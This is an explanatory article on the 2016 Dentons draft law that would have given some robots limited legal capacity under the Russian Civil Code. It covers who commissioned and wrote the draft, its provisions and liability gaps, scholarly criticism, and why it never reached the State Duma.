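# The "Grishin law" of 2016: how Russia's first draft law on robots was commissioned and written

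## Who commissioned the Grishin draft, and who wrote it?

The Grishin draft was a proposal to amend the Russian Civil Code so that some robots could hold property and make contracts in their own name. Two lawyers at Dentons, an international law firm, wrote it in December 2016 for their client Grishin Robotics, the investment firm of the Russian internet businessman Dmitry Grishin. Some later writers call it the "Grishin law", but nobody introduced it in the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, and it never became law.

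The fullest account is a 2017 paper by the two lawyers, Vladislav Arkhipov and Viktor Naumov, in the proceedings of a St Petersburg computer science institute. *Искусственный интеллект и автономные устройства в контексте права* ("Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in the context of law") includes the complete draft and explains how it came about.

### The legal terms

The Civil Code is Russia's main statute on private dealings. It settles who counts as a person in law, who owns what, how contracts work and who pays when someone is harmed. The draft would have changed the Code's first part (1994) and second part (1996).

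Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties under the law. A newborn child has it and so can inherit a flat, while a car lacks it and cannot own anything.

Both humans and legal entities can have legal capacity. A legal entity is an organisation, such as a company, that the law treats as having rights and duties separate from those of the people behind it. If a company fails to pay a supplier, the supplier can generally claim against the company's assets, but not the shareholders' savings. Arkhipov and Naumov used the fiction theory, which holds that a legal entity exists because the legal order creates it.

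Gadzhiev and Voinikanis (2018), in *Может ли робот быть субъектом права?* ("Can a robot be a subject of law?"), point out that Indian courts recognise Hindu idols as legal persons that can sue and be sued, represented by the people who look after them. In the early twentieth century, the maritime law of some states gave ships a similar status. Legal personhood changes only how people must deal with the ship. On this view, a robot would not need a mind to have legal capacity, and the question is whether giving it that capacity is useful. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis acknowledge that a narrower, "realist" understanding of law rules the idea out.

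The last term, "source of heightened danger", comes from Article 1079 of the Civil Code, which covers harm caused by hazardous activities and things, such as cars. A pedestrian injured by a car generally does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The car's possessor pays, meaning whoever lawfully uses it, which may be a firm that leases the car rather than its owner. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis trace the rule to the Civil Code of 1922 and credit A. G. Goikhbarg, one of that code's drafters, with including it. They count Russia among the first countries to adopt such a rule.

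According to Arkhipov and Naumov, Russia had no special regulation of robots beyond some provisions on drones and some industrial standards. Legally, a robot was a piece of property. The two lawyers proposed that some robots, which they called robot-agents, should also have limited legal capacity, partly on the model of the legal entity.

### Dmitry Grishin and his fund

Grishin co-founded Mail.ru Group, one of Russia's largest internet companies, and was its chief executive for years. He still held that job when he set up Grishin Robotics in June 2012 with $25 million. According to The Moscow Times' *Grishin Funding Robotics* (2012), the fund would be based in New York and back early-stage companies. Grishin wanted to fund robots for the mass market, in fields such as transport, entertainment or health care, rather than factory machinery.

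Grishin stepped down as chief executive of Mail.ru in October 2016 but was still its chairman when the draft appeared two months later, which is probably why news reports introduced him by his Mail.ru title. The client, though, was the robotics fund, Grishin Robotics. Dentons and its lawyers name the fund every time they describe the commission, and they do not mention Mail.ru in connection with it.

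No state body commissioned the draft. *A law firm has composed a draft law for Russia*, an article in the trade magazine *Australasian Lawyer*, wrongly says that Dentons was helping "a government" to draft regulations, which that government hoped to enact early the following year. The article correctly names Grishin Robotics as the client.

It is harder to tell how far the draft was Grishin's own. East-West Digital News' *From EU to Russia, lawmakers call for robot legislation*, drawing on the business daily Vedomosti, reports that Grishin himself proposed the law. Naumov encouraged that reading in *Вызовы праву в эпоху цифровой экономики* ("Challenges to law in the age of the digital economy"), his slides for a lecture in May 2018, where he called the text "Dmitry Grishin's bill" and then listed himself and Arkhipov as its authors. That division of labour looks right, since Grishin ordered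 the draft and spoke for it in public, and there is no sign that he wrote any of its clauses.

Grishin's reasons for wanting a law are known only secondhand and in little detail. *Legal aspects in the legislation of robotics*, by Kremlyov and Vimyatnina, repeats some of his remarks from an article that the news site Meduza published on 17 December 2016. He compared robots to animals because artificial intelligence has no emotions but can act independently, and to legal entities because a robot is a "special legal design". He believed the concept was the first of its kind in the world. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina disagree, noting that people had been discussing such ideas for several years, sometimes in more detail, including in the European Parliament.

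These remarks concern the shape of the law, not why an investor would commission one. The motive may have been commercial, since someone with money in consumer robots gains from knowing in advance who will pay when a robot hurts a customer, but nothing in Grishin's reported words confirms this.

### The two lawyers and their earlier drafts

Naumov, the senior of the two authors, was a partner at Dentons. He headed its Russian practice in intellectual property, information technology and telecommunications, and managed its St Petersburg office. Arkhipov was counsel, a rank for experienced lawyers who are not partners.

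Both men were also associate professors at St Petersburg State University. Naumov taught in the department of state and administrative law, and was a senior researcher in information law at the Russian Academy of Sciences. Arkhipov worked on the theory and history of law, and also studied the legal problems of computer games and virtual worlds. They already wrote together, and in 2016 they published a study of how Russian law defines personal data and, with two co-authors, an "open concept" for regulating the Internet of Things, meaning everyday devices that collect and exchange data over a network.

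The "open concept" was also a Dentons project and a close forerunner of the robot draft. The firm produced it in May 2016 with RUSSOFT, an association of Russian software developers, and the two presented it for debate at an industry conference on 7 June. In its press release a week later, Dentons (2016) described the aim as a common legal vocabulary and a shared view of the problems. The topics included personal data, information security and competition. Another topic, "automated actions and automated contracts", is close to a question the robot draft took up in December, which was how the law should treat a deal in which no human took a direct part. Dentons invited anyone interested to request the text and send comments.

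Dentons called the Internet of Things concept Russia's first attempt at "such a document", intended to draw attention to the subject and start an open discussion. A year later, Arkhipov and Naumov introduced the robot draft in almost the same words. In a September 2017 press release, Dentons (2017) placed the robot draft in a series of its concepts that also dealt with 3D printing and virtual worlds.

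The robot draft differed from the Internet of Things concept in two ways. It had a private client, whereas the earlier document was a joint venture with a trade association. It also went beyond principles and terminology to statutory language, with numbered articles ready to insert into the Civil Code. Dentons still called it a "concept" of a bill, which fits the drafters' statement that they were not offering a text for parliament to use as it stood.

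### Which office, which year, how many authors?

The evidence suggests that the draft was written in St Petersburg. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis attribute it by name to staff of the Dentons office there. Arkhipov and Naumov both give a work address on Nevsky Prospect, the city's main street, and Naumov ran the office. The addresses don't prove where the work was done. Dentons also had twelve technology lawyers in Moscow, against eleven in St Petersburg, by the count in a lecture of December 2018 (Naumov, in *Вызову праву в условиях цифровой трансформации общества*, on law and the digital transformation of society). Some of the Moscow lawyers may have helped, but no source used here credits them.

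A published article contradicts the drafters on both the year and the authorship. *Ethical and legal aspects of the use of artificial intelligence* (Vasiliev, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) agrees that Grishin Robotics was the client, but dates the draft to 2017 and attributes it to a group from Robopravo, a Russian research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI. It lists Arkhipov, Naumov and Andrey Neznamov, the head of Robopravo, as the three authors.

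The date is wrong. Meduza was already covering Grishin's proposal on 17 December 2016, and East-West Digital News also dates it to that month, as do Arkhipov and Naumov.

The evidence on who wrote the draft is fairly strong, though it comes mostly from interested parties, since Arkhipov and Naumov name only themselves. The Dentons press release of September 2017 announced a cooperation agreement with Robopravo and was the natural place to mention the centre's help if it had helped to write the Grishin draft. Dentons described the draft there as the firm's own work for Grishin Robotics. In the lecture of December 2018, Naumov credited the robotics bill of December 2016 to Arkhipov and himself, and the Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, a proposed set of international rules from November 2017, to Neznamov and himself. Neznamov was by then a colleague at Dentons, so Naumov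 had little reason not to credit him for the bill if he had worked on it.

Neznamov does not seem to have claimed to have written the draft either. *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, Realnoe Vremya's interview with him about the convention, covers the history of robot regulation in several countries, but he never mentions the Grishin draft in it. He may have read or commented on the text informally in 2016. Only Vasiliev, Kulikov and colleagues say he was an author.

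The later partnership between Dentons and Robopravo probably explains their mistake, though this is an inference that none of the people involved have confirmed. From the autumn of 2017 the two organisations were hard to tell apart from outside. Neznamov edited Robopravo's November 2017 digest with support from Dentons, and attached the draft convention to it. Realnoe Vremya attributed the convention to Robopravo's experts, while Miriam McNabb, the editor of the drone news site DRONELIFE, attributed it to Dentons. McNabb described both Naumov and Neznamov as members of the firm, and added that the convention had grown out of the December 2016 draft for Grishin Robotics. By October 2018 Neznamov really was at Dentons, as counsel and head of its new legal technology laboratory. Dentons (2018) also described the convention as building on the Grishin commission when it announced the laboratory.

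By 2019 there were therefore two documents on robots, a year apart. Naumov's name was on both, and a law firm and a research centre shared the credit for the second, so it would have been easy to mistake the two for one. The wrong year may have a simpler explanation. Vasiliev, Kulikov and colleagues cite Arkhipov and Naumov's article, which came out in 2017, and they may have taken its date for that of the draft.

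## What did the draft say?

The text that Arkhipov and Naumov published in 2017 takes up about four pages and has three articles. Article 1 adds a chapter on robot-agents and a separate article on robots to the first part of the Civil Code. Article 2 adds a paragraph on dangerous robots to the second part. Article 3 supplies definitions to use until parliament passes a general law on robotics.

The two lawyers' own summary, a few pages earlier, lists things that are not in the text: classes of robots by field of use (household, medical, transport and so on), the duties of sellers, and rules on who may access a robot's information system. The lawyers were also drafting the general robotics law at the time, so the summary may partly describe that law.

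### Robots among persons and among things

The Civil Code covers persons first and then the objects they can have rights over. Its chapters on persons deal with citizens, then legal entities, then the state and municipalities. They end at Article 127, and the provisions on objects begin at Article 128.

The draft put robots in the Civil Code's provisions on both persons and objects. The new Chapter 5.1, with Articles 127.1 to 127.8, would have come last in the provisions on persons, right after those on the state. The new Article 138 would have gone in the provisions on objects, taking a number left empty when the Code's old article on intellectual property lapsed in 2008.

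Article 137, next to that slot, covers animals. As Zvorykina (2013) explains in *Животные как объект гражданских прав* ("Animals as an object of civil rights"), the general rules on property apply to animals except where a statute or other legal act provides otherwise. Draft Article 138 has the same sentence with robots in place of animals, and adds only that the Code itself may also make exceptions. Each article then sets out a prohibition, on cruelty to animals in Article 137 and on building harmful functions into robots in draft Article 138.

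The drafters based part of Chapter 5.1 on the Code's definition of a legal entity. Under Article 48, a legal entity has separate property, answers for its obligations with that property, and can acquire rights and take on duties in its own name. The drafters gave the robot-agent all of this in nearly identical words. A legal entity can also sue and be sued, but a robot-agent could take part in civil proceedings only where a statute allowed it. Grishin's comparisons with animals and with legal entities therefore each had a model in the existing Code.

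Anisimov (2026), in *Правосубъектность роботов* ("Legal personality of robots"), writes that Russian proposals for a robotics law stopped short of full legal personality and aimed instead to clarify the robot's position as an object. That is a fair description of Article 138, but not of Chapter 5.1, which gives robot-agents limited legal capacity.

### How a robot becomes a robot-agent

Article 3 defines a robot as a device that can act, determine its own actions and assess their consequences using information from outside, without full human control. A robot-agent is a robot whose owner has decided to use it in civil dealings, such as buying, selling and hiring, and whose design makes it suitable for them.

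The change of status takes two steps. The manufacturer first registers the model, rather than each machine, in a voluntary state register. The owner of a particular robot then declares publicly that it has started to operate as a robot-agent, and the robot's legal capacity begins then. Until that declaration, the robot's actions count as its possessor's. If the model later drops out of the register, the owner is responsible to third parties for the robot's actions, subject to the owner's contract with the possessor and to other laws.

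The drafters left the form of the declaration to the future robotics law. They set no minimum for the robot's property and did not require insurance. A customer could not tell from a register of models alone whether a particular machine was a robot-agent or how much money it had.

A state authority could have filled some of these gaps. It would have decided which kinds of activity robot-agents could work in, and it could have added restrictions and requirements for robots, owners and possessors, possibly including compulsory insurance. The Russian government would have been that authority until the general robotics law took effect.

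### How a robot-agent would do business

A robot-agent could make a contract for itself or as the representative of its owner or possessor. To make it a representative, the owner or possessor had to announce this publicly and place a record in the robot's information system, signed with an electronic signature equivalent to a handwritten one. Anyone about to make a contract with the robot had to be able to find out whom it represented and how far its powers went. If the announcement or the record was missing, the robot was treated as acting for itself, which determined whose money was at stake if something went wrong.

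The possessor would normally manage the robot by changing the settings of its software or databases. The drafters compared this person to the highest governing body of a company and let the rules on such bodies apply by analogy. The draft did not count altering the registered model as management, and it barred owners and possessors from doing so. Anyone who did had to suspend the robot until the register was updated.

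Every robot-agent also needed an emergency function for legal conflicts that its own system could not resolve. The other party to a deal could trigger it, suspending the legal relationship until a human or a legal entity that owned or possessed the robot stepped in. Anyone who used the function without good reason had to pay for any resulting losses. If a robot refused a return because the receipt had the wrong date, for example, the customer could call in the owner but would risk having to pay, since the draft does not define a good reason.

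Under the draft, only the human or legal entity that owned a robot could represent it in court or before the police. In a dispute over whether the robot or its owner should pay, the owner would therefore represent both.

The draft allowed one robot-agent to own or lease another. If a technical fault made it impossible to tell who owned or possessed a robot, the law would treat the last human or legal entity known for certain to have held that position as the owner or possessor.

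Article 127.8 let the future robotics law provide for self-regulatory organisations, industry bodies that write binding standards for their members. Their codes of conduct could bind robot-agents as well as the robots' owners and possessors, and could be enforced by changing a robot's software.

### Banned functions and excluded software

Article 138 bans anyone from building, maintaining or operating a civilian robot with parts or functions knowingly intended to harm people or to break Russian law in other ways. The ban covers all civilian robots, including those that never become robot-agents, but not military robots. The word "knowingly" probably also excludes equipment that is merely dangerous, such as the blade of a robotic mower. The article sets no penalty.

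Article 3 excludes most software. Even if a program meets every other part of the definition of a robot, the rules apply only if it belongs to the information system of a separate device meant to carry out physical actions autonomously. The rules would not cover a trading program on a stockbroker's server, but they might cover a vending machine that chose its own suppliers.

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis read the draft differently. Since a robot-agent exists only to take part in civil dealings, they supposed that the drafters had in mind fairly simple computer programs of the kind that businesses had used for decades. They compared these programs to the "electronic agents" in a 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3, at least in the version that Arkhipov and Naumov printed, because the drafters wanted a machine with a body, though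 not necessarily a clever one.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

Under the general rule in Article 127.3, the owner and the possessor are liable for the robot-agent's actions, but only up to the value of the property they own and have handed over to it. A shareholder's risk in a company is limited in much the same way.

The limit seems not to apply where liability arises from the robot's nature as property, for example when a dangerous robot injures a passer-by. The possessor is then liable under Article 1079, the Code's rule on sources of heightened danger, as the possessor of a car is.

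In either situation, the owner or possessor can avoid liability by proving that the actions of whoever developed, made or maintained the robot caused the harm. That person or company is then liable even without fault, unless another law provides otherwise.

Under Article 2 of the draft, a robot is a source of heightened danger if its design or settings make harm more likely because a human cannot fully control it. The drafters took most of this from the Supreme Court. Sukhanov (2026), in *Законопроект об искусственном интеллекте и гражданско-правовые проблемы цифровизации* ("The bill on artificial intelligence and the civil-law problems of digitalisation"), quotes the court's wording from a ruling of January 2010, and the key phrase in the draft is almost identical. However, the draft already defines a robot partly by its lack of full human control, so the only real question for a judge would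 be whether that lack of control made harm more likely.

The same paragraph treats robot-agents as property for the purposes of Article 1079, except when one robot-agent possesses another. The possessing robot is then itself liable for the harm, whether or not it was at fault. The paragraph also provides that Article 1079 does not apply where robot-agents act as parties and make deals in their own name.

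### An example: 300,000 roubles and a loss of 500,000

Suppose a company owns a delivery robot and leases it to a courier firm under a registered contract. The manufacturer has registered the model, and the owner has declared the robot a robot-agent and allocated 300,000 roubles to it. The robot then causes a loss of 500,000 roubles.

If the robot agreed in its own name to deliver a box of phones and lost them, Article 1079 would not apply, because the claim would arise from a contract. The robot would be liable up to the 300,000 roubles it holds. The owner and the courier firm would be liable only up to the value of what they gave the robot, which is apparently the same 300,000, so the customer would be left 200,000 roubles short.

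Without the owner's declaration, the robot's actions would have counted as the courier firm's, and the firm would have owed all 500,000 roubles. It would have owed the same amount if the robot had been acting as its representative. A public statement by the owner can therefore shift 200,000 roubles of loss from the firm to its customer.

The draft leaves some questions open even in this simple case. Article 127.1 gives the robot property of its own, but Article 127.3 refers to property that still belongs to the owner or possessor and that the robot merely holds or uses. If the 300,000 still belongs to the owner, the owner's other creditors might claim it before the customer does. It is also unclear from the text whether the customer could have the robot itself sold to cover the debt. The draft also doesn't prevent the owner from taking the money back the day before the phones go missing.

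Now suppose the robot runs into a pedestrian, whose treatment and lost earnings come to 500,000 roubles. If the robot is a source of heightened danger, the courier firm pays as its possessor, without proof of fault. The 300,000 limit does not seem to apply, since it appears only in the general rule, so the pedestrian should recover the full amount.

The answer is much less clear for a small robot that moves at walking pace, because it might not count as a heightened danger. A court could apply the general rule and limit compensation to 300,000 roubles. It could also treat the robot as property that had caused harm and make the courier firm pay the rest, but the draft refers such cases to Article 1079, which covers only heightened dangers. The pedestrian could therefore receive less money because the robot was safer, which is very unlikely to have been the intention.

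The draft also leaves unclear what would happen if the robot hit the customer while handing over the parcel. Article 1079 does not apply when a robot-agent enters into contracts in its own name. The drafters probably meant to exclude only claims for broken contracts, but a courier firm's lawyer could argue that the injury happened under a contract and that the limit should still apply.

The rule on robots that possess other robots opens a wider gap. If the courier firm arranged for a second robot-agent to lease the delivery robot, the second robot would be the possessor and would owe the pedestrian 500,000 roubles, but it could pay only what it had. The draft allows such arrangements, though the state authority could have banned them.

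Finally, suppose that the manufacturer's faulty brakes caused the accident. If the courier firm proves this, the manufacturer owes the full 500,000 roubles whether or not it was careless. The same would apply if a manufacturing fault had made the robot lose the phones. This is better for the customer, since a manufacturer is likely to have more than 300,000 roubles.

The pedestrian may be worse off under the draft. Ordinarily, the possessor of a car cannot avoid liability to an injured person by blaming the manufacturer. The defence in Article 127.3 applies "in any of the cases" the article covers, which, read literally, include injuries from dangerous robots. The pedestrian would then have to bring a new claim against the manufacturer. But the draft also places such injuries under Article 1079, which has no such defence, and it does not specify which article prevails. It also does not specify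 how a developer, a manufacturer and a repair firm would split the damages if each had contributed to the fault.

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis consider a self-learning drone that injures someone. The software may be defective, or the owner may have trained the drone badly, but the harm may also be very hard to trace to either cause, because a machine that learns is never wholly predictable. Under the draft, the possessor of a dangerous robot would bear that risk, because the possessor would have to prove that someone else was the cause.

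### Should a robot have legal capacity at all?

Vasiliev, Kulikov and colleagues complained in 2019 that the draft did not clearly distinguish harm that a robot causes as a legal person from harm that it causes as property. The example of the slow robot and the pedestrian supports their complaint. The researchers would hold a robot liable only if it had enough property or carried liability insurance, and the draft guarantees neither.

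They also feared that limited liability would let manufacturers and owners avoid paying. The lost phones support this fear about owners. The fear is less convincing for manufacturers, because the draft makes them liable even when they are not at fault.

Arkhipov and Naumov base their defence on the fiction theory of legal entities, arguing that if the law can create a company, it can create a robot-agent. Vasiliev, Kulikov and colleagues accept this much, and see no formal obstacle to extending the fiction to an autonomous robot. But the theory shows only that lawmakers could do this, and the drafters did not claim much more. They left open whether giving robot-agents limited legal capacity made sense, and allowed that the question was perhaps not yet pressing in practice.

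Gadzhiev and Voinikanis think the choice depends on costs and benefits. They borrow this approach from the American judge Richard Posner, who proposed using it instead of philosophical argument to settle the legal status of animals. They see a better way of sharing out liability as the main benefit of making robots legal persons, but the case for doing so becomes doubtful if a robot cannot pay for the harm it does. They suggest compulsory registration and insurance as one solution, and think lawmakers might one day treat robots as a special kind of legal entity or as "quasi-subjects".

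The draft as it stands does poorly by that test. Its register is voluntary, and the robot's ability to pay depends on how much its owner chooses to put in.

Uvarkin (2026), in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* ("The autonomy of a person and the autonomy of AI systems"), objects to the comparison with companies, replying to another article that Arkhipov and Naumov published in 2017. He argues that a company's will always comes from human beings, through its directors or members, so companies are no precedent for a legal person without people behind it. He adds that a business can already use a company to set property aside and make it liable for debts. An "electronic agent" with its own property, he says, would duplicate this and let the developers and operators who actually caused the harm escape liability. Sukhanov similarly thinks that proposals to make AI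 a legal person suggest that developers or users want to pass their liability on to it.

The argument about will is weaker against this draft, because a robot-agent would still have had a human or a company behind it, and normally a possessor who controlled its settings. The argument about duplication is much harder to answer. The owner of the delivery robot could set up an ordinary limited company, put the robot and the 300,000 roubles into it, and let the company make the contracts. This would limit the owner's risk in much the same way. The customer who lost the phones would be better off than under the draft, because the robot would clearly be among the company's assets and the existing insolvency rules would apply.

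A robot does not need legal capacity to make a binding contract. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis note that, according to the official commentary on the 2005 UN convention, a computer's operations count as the acts of the person or company on whose behalf it runs.

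## What was the draft meant to achieve, and how was it presented?

Arkhipov and Naumov wrote the draft to start a discussion among experts. In their 2017 article, they said they wanted the discussion to focus on how the law could already deal with robots, so that Russia would be ready when robots became common in everyday life. They also wanted it to cover robotics as a whole, not just single topics such as drones.

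In a disclaimer, the drafters described the text as a starting point for academic and practical debate, built by "theoretical modelling" within current Russian law. They did not claim that lawmakers could use it directly in that form. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis accepted this description a year later, writing that the drafters' ultimate goal was expert discussion rather than a change in the law.

The disclaimer, published months after the event, was probably not an attempt to lower expectations. Australasian Lawyer had already reported, apparently in December 2016, that the draft's main purpose was to start a discussion.

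Still, the drafters hoped for eventual legislation. They thought their initiative could become the basis for Russian rule-making on robotics, and in 2017 they were revising the draft and writing a separate robotics law. Some of the labels they chose were misleading, and anyone who saw only these could easily have thought that a law was on its way. The subtitle of their article refers to the development of "the first Russian law on robotics". Dentons called the draft a "concept" of a bill in 2017, but a year later described it simply as "the first robotics draft law in Russia".

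### Why the drafters wanted to start early

Arkhipov and Naumov believed that Russia was seriously behind in robotics and that the state was ignoring the opportunities. They wanted a national plan for building a robotics industry, with new legislation as one part of it.

The two lawyers also argued that law tends to lag behind technology, as it had with cars and aircraft. Russians had used the internet widely for more than fifteen years, yet lawmakers were still producing what the two called "patches" instead of a balanced system. They wrote, without giving figures, that technology was developing exponentially, while a new branch of law needs slow and careful work. They concluded that this work had to begin before the problems became common.

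The two lawyers cited two deaths as warnings. In 2015 a robotic arm killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, and later a car running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, crashed and killed its driver. The lawyers remarked that "driver" was already a somewhat loose term for the person in the car. They saw a need for laws on liability for what robots do or fail to do, and found none.

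Gadzhiev and Voinikanis report that Tesla avoided liability for two fatal crashes in 2016, one in the United States and one in China. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that the maker of a self-driving car should not be held responsible for every accident, just as a lift manufacturer is not held responsible every time a lift gets stuck.

These cases support the view that liability needed attention, but they are a weak argument for this draft. Its main novelty, legal capacity for robots, had nothing to do with either death. The Civil Code already classed cars as a source of heightened danger. The Volkswagen robot worked in a factory, and Arkhipov and Naumov thought factories less urgent because complex industrial machines operate in an area legally and physically separate from the rest of life. They expected the need for regulation to grow sharply once similar devices spread beyond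 such places.

Their case for discussing legal capacity was more theoretical. They wanted legal theory to get ahead of practice for once, and thought parts of the question might already have practical uses. They cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who considered the status of robots as "quasi-agents" one of the most important legal problems in robotics because people were handing more and more of their tasks to machines.

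### Why only the Civil Code?

The drafters chose a simplified model for the first version, which amended only the Civil Code. They planned to revise the text after experts had discussed it and to write a special law on robotics as the main document. A package of changes to administrative law, information law and other fields would accompany that law.

They considered both administrative law and information law essential. Administrative law would let the state supervise robots and keep them safe. Information law mattered because every robot contains an information system, usually with a network connection, and may therefore handle personal data. They cited the American legal scholar Ryan Calo, who had argued that robotics combines, for the first time, data processing with the ability to cause physical harm.

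Vasiliev, Kulikov and colleagues describe the drafters as rather cautious, because the drafters addressed only the most pressing issues and left the basic law for later. In their abstract, however, they suggest that the draft could have been the most courageous in the world. Both descriptions are partly true, since the draft was narrow in scope but radical in content. It is less clear that the draft addressed the most pressing issues, because even the drafters doubted that legal capacity for robots was urgent.

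For the longer term, the two lawyers proposed four steps:

1. The state decides on its strategy and priorities, assesses the country's technical capabilities, and adopts a national policy on robotics that includes a section on law.
2. Parliament passes a framework law, perhaps called "On robotics in the Russian Federation". It classifies robots, sets out the rights and duties of manufacturers, sellers, possessors and users, and provides rules for registering models and for deciding which robots are sources of heightened danger.
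3. Parliament amends the existing laws in packages. The list includes the Civil Code, the Criminal Code, the Code of Administrative Offences, and the laws on consumer protection, road safety and health care.
4. Government agencies adjust their own regulations. The drafters thought this step extremely important, because it turns general rules into working procedures.

They wanted a broad debate to shape all this, with software and robot developers, philosophers, sociologists, politicians and economists taking part alongside lawyers.

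In the drafters' own plan, changes to the Civil Code belong to the third step, so the 2016 draft came too early. This explains some of its gaps, since it leaves many details to a robotics law that did not exist. Such gaps are acceptable in a discussion paper but would have been a serious problem in a statute.

### From the announcement to the full text

Dentons announced the draft on its website in December 2016, under a headline that translates as "Lawyers and science fiction: Dentons has developed Russia's first draft law on robotics". Arkhipov and Naumov's article cites the announcement by month only, but the proposal was public by 17 December, when Meduza covered it. Vedomosti also reported on it that month, according to East-West Digital News.

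Dentons also sought comments. Australasian Lawyer reported that the draft had already gone to Russian scientific and academic institutions for feedback, but did not name them. Arkhipov and Naumov later wrote that the draft had caused wide discussion, but did not describe the responses or explain what they had changed as a result.

The full text appeared in their 2017 article, in the sixth issue of that year's proceedings. They were still checking the article's references on 6 July 2017, more than six months after the announcement. The Russian database Math-Net.Ru, which hosts the article's English abstract, lists 24 papers that cite it.

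### Did the government plan to enact it?

Nothing in the drafters' account supports Australasian Lawyer's claim that the government hoped to enact the draft early the next year. The claim also fits poorly with the magazine's own report that the draft was out for comment. It conflicts, too, with East-West Digital News's report that the speaker of the State Duma, Vyacheslav Volodin, said on 12 February 2017 that laws on relations between robots and humans could be adopted "as early as 2022".

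The magazine made a smaller mistake about liability. In its summary, the owner and possessor become responsible once the manufacturer or maintainer has transferred responsibility to them. The printed draft requires no such transfer.

The impression that the draft was a government project persisted. In January 2018, McNabb wrote that Russia was among the first countries to seek to regulate robotics and gave the Dentons draft as the example. She named Grishin Robotics as the client, but a reader could still mistake a private company's proposal for state policy.

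### Four crimes and Asimov's laws

East-West Digital News also reported in February 2017 that the draft described four situations that would count as crimes. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina give a similar list, apparently from Meduza's article, but present it as Grishin's own view of when criminal prosecution should apply.

| East-West Digital News | Kremlyov and Vimyatnina |
|---|---|
| Creating a killer robot designed to commit a crime | Creating a robot in order to commit offences |
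| Disabling the software and hardware that prevent harm to humans | Switching off a function concerned with harm to a person |
| Building a robot capable of harming humans | Creating a robot without that function |
| Building a robot that cannot "understand" that someone could use it to harm humans | Creating a robot without realising that someone could use it to harm a person |

The lists are similar enough to suggest a common source, but the last two items differ. Read literally, the third item in the news report would make it a crime to build a car with an autopilot. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina's English is unclear here, but they probably mean a robot without a safeguard against harming people. Their fourth item is about a careless maker, while the one in East-West Digital News is about a robot that lacks understanding. Their version makes more sense as criminal law, since courts can punish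 a person for failing to foresee a danger. A translator may have mistaken whose understanding was meant.

None of the four offences appears in the printed draft. The ban on harmful functions in Article 138 overlaps with the first offence, but it carries no penalty. The draft amends only the Civil Code, and in Russia only the Criminal Code can make an act a crime. Arkhipov and Naumov left changes to the Criminal Code for the third step of their plan. Most likely, Grishin was talking about what the law should eventually punish, and someone later mistook this for a summary of the draft. East-West Digital News got its material second-hand, crediting Reuters and the news site Russia Beyond The Headlines.

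Grishin's remarks about Isaac Asimov also changed in the retelling. In a 1942 story, Asimov gave robots three laws: do not harm humans or let them come to harm, obey humans unless this breaks the first law, and protect yourself unless this breaks the first two. According to Kremlyov and Vimyatnina, Grishin said the concept was based partly on these laws. East-West Digital News reports only that he thought Asimov's laws could be relevant when applying the Russian law.

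The weaker version fits the text better. The draft does not mention Asimov and imposes no general duty on robots to obey humans or protect themselves. The ban in Article 138 resembles part of Asimov's first law, but it applies to the people who build, maintain and operate robots. Grishin may have been thinking of the industry codes of conduct in Article 127.8, which could have put such rules into a robot's software, though this is only a guess.

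### Was there an earlier version?

Some of the differences between the reports and the printed draft may instead be due to later revisions. Arkhipov and Naumov do not say whether they printed the December 2016 text or a revised one, and they had more than six months to change it.

The best evidence for an earlier version of the draft comes from accounts of how it compared robots with legal entities. Australasian Lawyer reported that the law on legal entities could apply by analogy to civil-law relations with robot-agents. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis describe a more precise rule, under which the law on legal entities could apply when a robot-agent was a party to a contract, and property law when it was the object of the deal. The printed draft has no such rule. Its only express analogy of this kind is narrower, between a robot's manager and a company's highest governing body.

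Two careless summaries could explain this, since the drafters borrowed so much from company law. But the rule that Gadzhiev and Voinikanis describe is rather specific for a mistake, and it matches the magazine's earlier report. They may have used Dentons' announcement or an earlier version of the draft. If the clause excluding most software was added later, an earlier version might also explain why they thought the drafters had simple computer programs in mind.

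There is less reason to think that an earlier version contained the four crimes. Australasian Lawyer described the draft in some detail, including the register, liability and representation, but did not mention any offences. Both questions remain open, though a comparison with the December text would settle them.

### The European Parliament's resolution

On 16 February 2017, about two months after the Grishin draft became public, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution made recommendations to the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, and like the draft was not itself a law. East-West Digital News covered the two initiatives together the next day, reporting that the Parliament had called for EU-wide rules on liability and ethics but rejected a tax on robot owners.

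According to Gadzhiev and Voinikanis, the Parliament considered two models for future legislation: liability without fault, and liability for whoever was in a position to reduce the risk. For the time being, it wanted responsibility to rest with a human, not a robot. It raised a special status of "electronic persons" only as a long-term option for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Such robots would be responsible for any harm they caused, and might have rights and duties when they dealt independently with others.

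Vasiliev, Kulikov and colleagues quote a member of the Parliament, Lebreton, who objected even to this distant prospect, saying that the status would free producers and users from responsibility and please "powerful lobbies". In *Этические и правовые аспекты робототехники* ("Ethical and legal aspects of robotics"), Vasilyev and Vasilyeva (2019) nonetheless judge that the resolution took a cautious approach to liability.

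The Grishin draft went further in offering wording that would have given some robots legal capacity as soon as the law and the register were in place, and it did not reserve that status for the most advanced machines. It was more conservative about injuries. An electronic person would have paid for any harm it caused, whereas under the draft a human or a company would normally have paid when a dangerous robot hurt someone.

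## Why did the draft never reach the State Duma, and what came after it?

Grishin Robotics and Dentons could not introduce the draft in the State Duma themselves. Under Article 104 of the Russian Constitution, only the president, the government, the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament), its individual members, Duma deputies and regional parliaments may introduce bills, along with the Constitutional Court and the Supreme Court on matters within their jurisdiction. The two firms would have needed a sponsor, though a single deputy would have been enough.

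Article 104 also requires the government's formal opinion on any bill that would cost the federal budget money. The Grishin draft provided for a new state register, so it would probably have needed such an opinion.

### How certain is it that nobody introduced the draft?

The evidence that the draft never reached the State Duma is indirect but fairly strong. No account of the draft cited here mentions a sponsor, a bill number or a date of introduction, whereas Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's briefing on a later bill, gives that bill's number, 1271570-8. A search of the Duma's public database of bills would settle the matter, but none of these accounts reports one.

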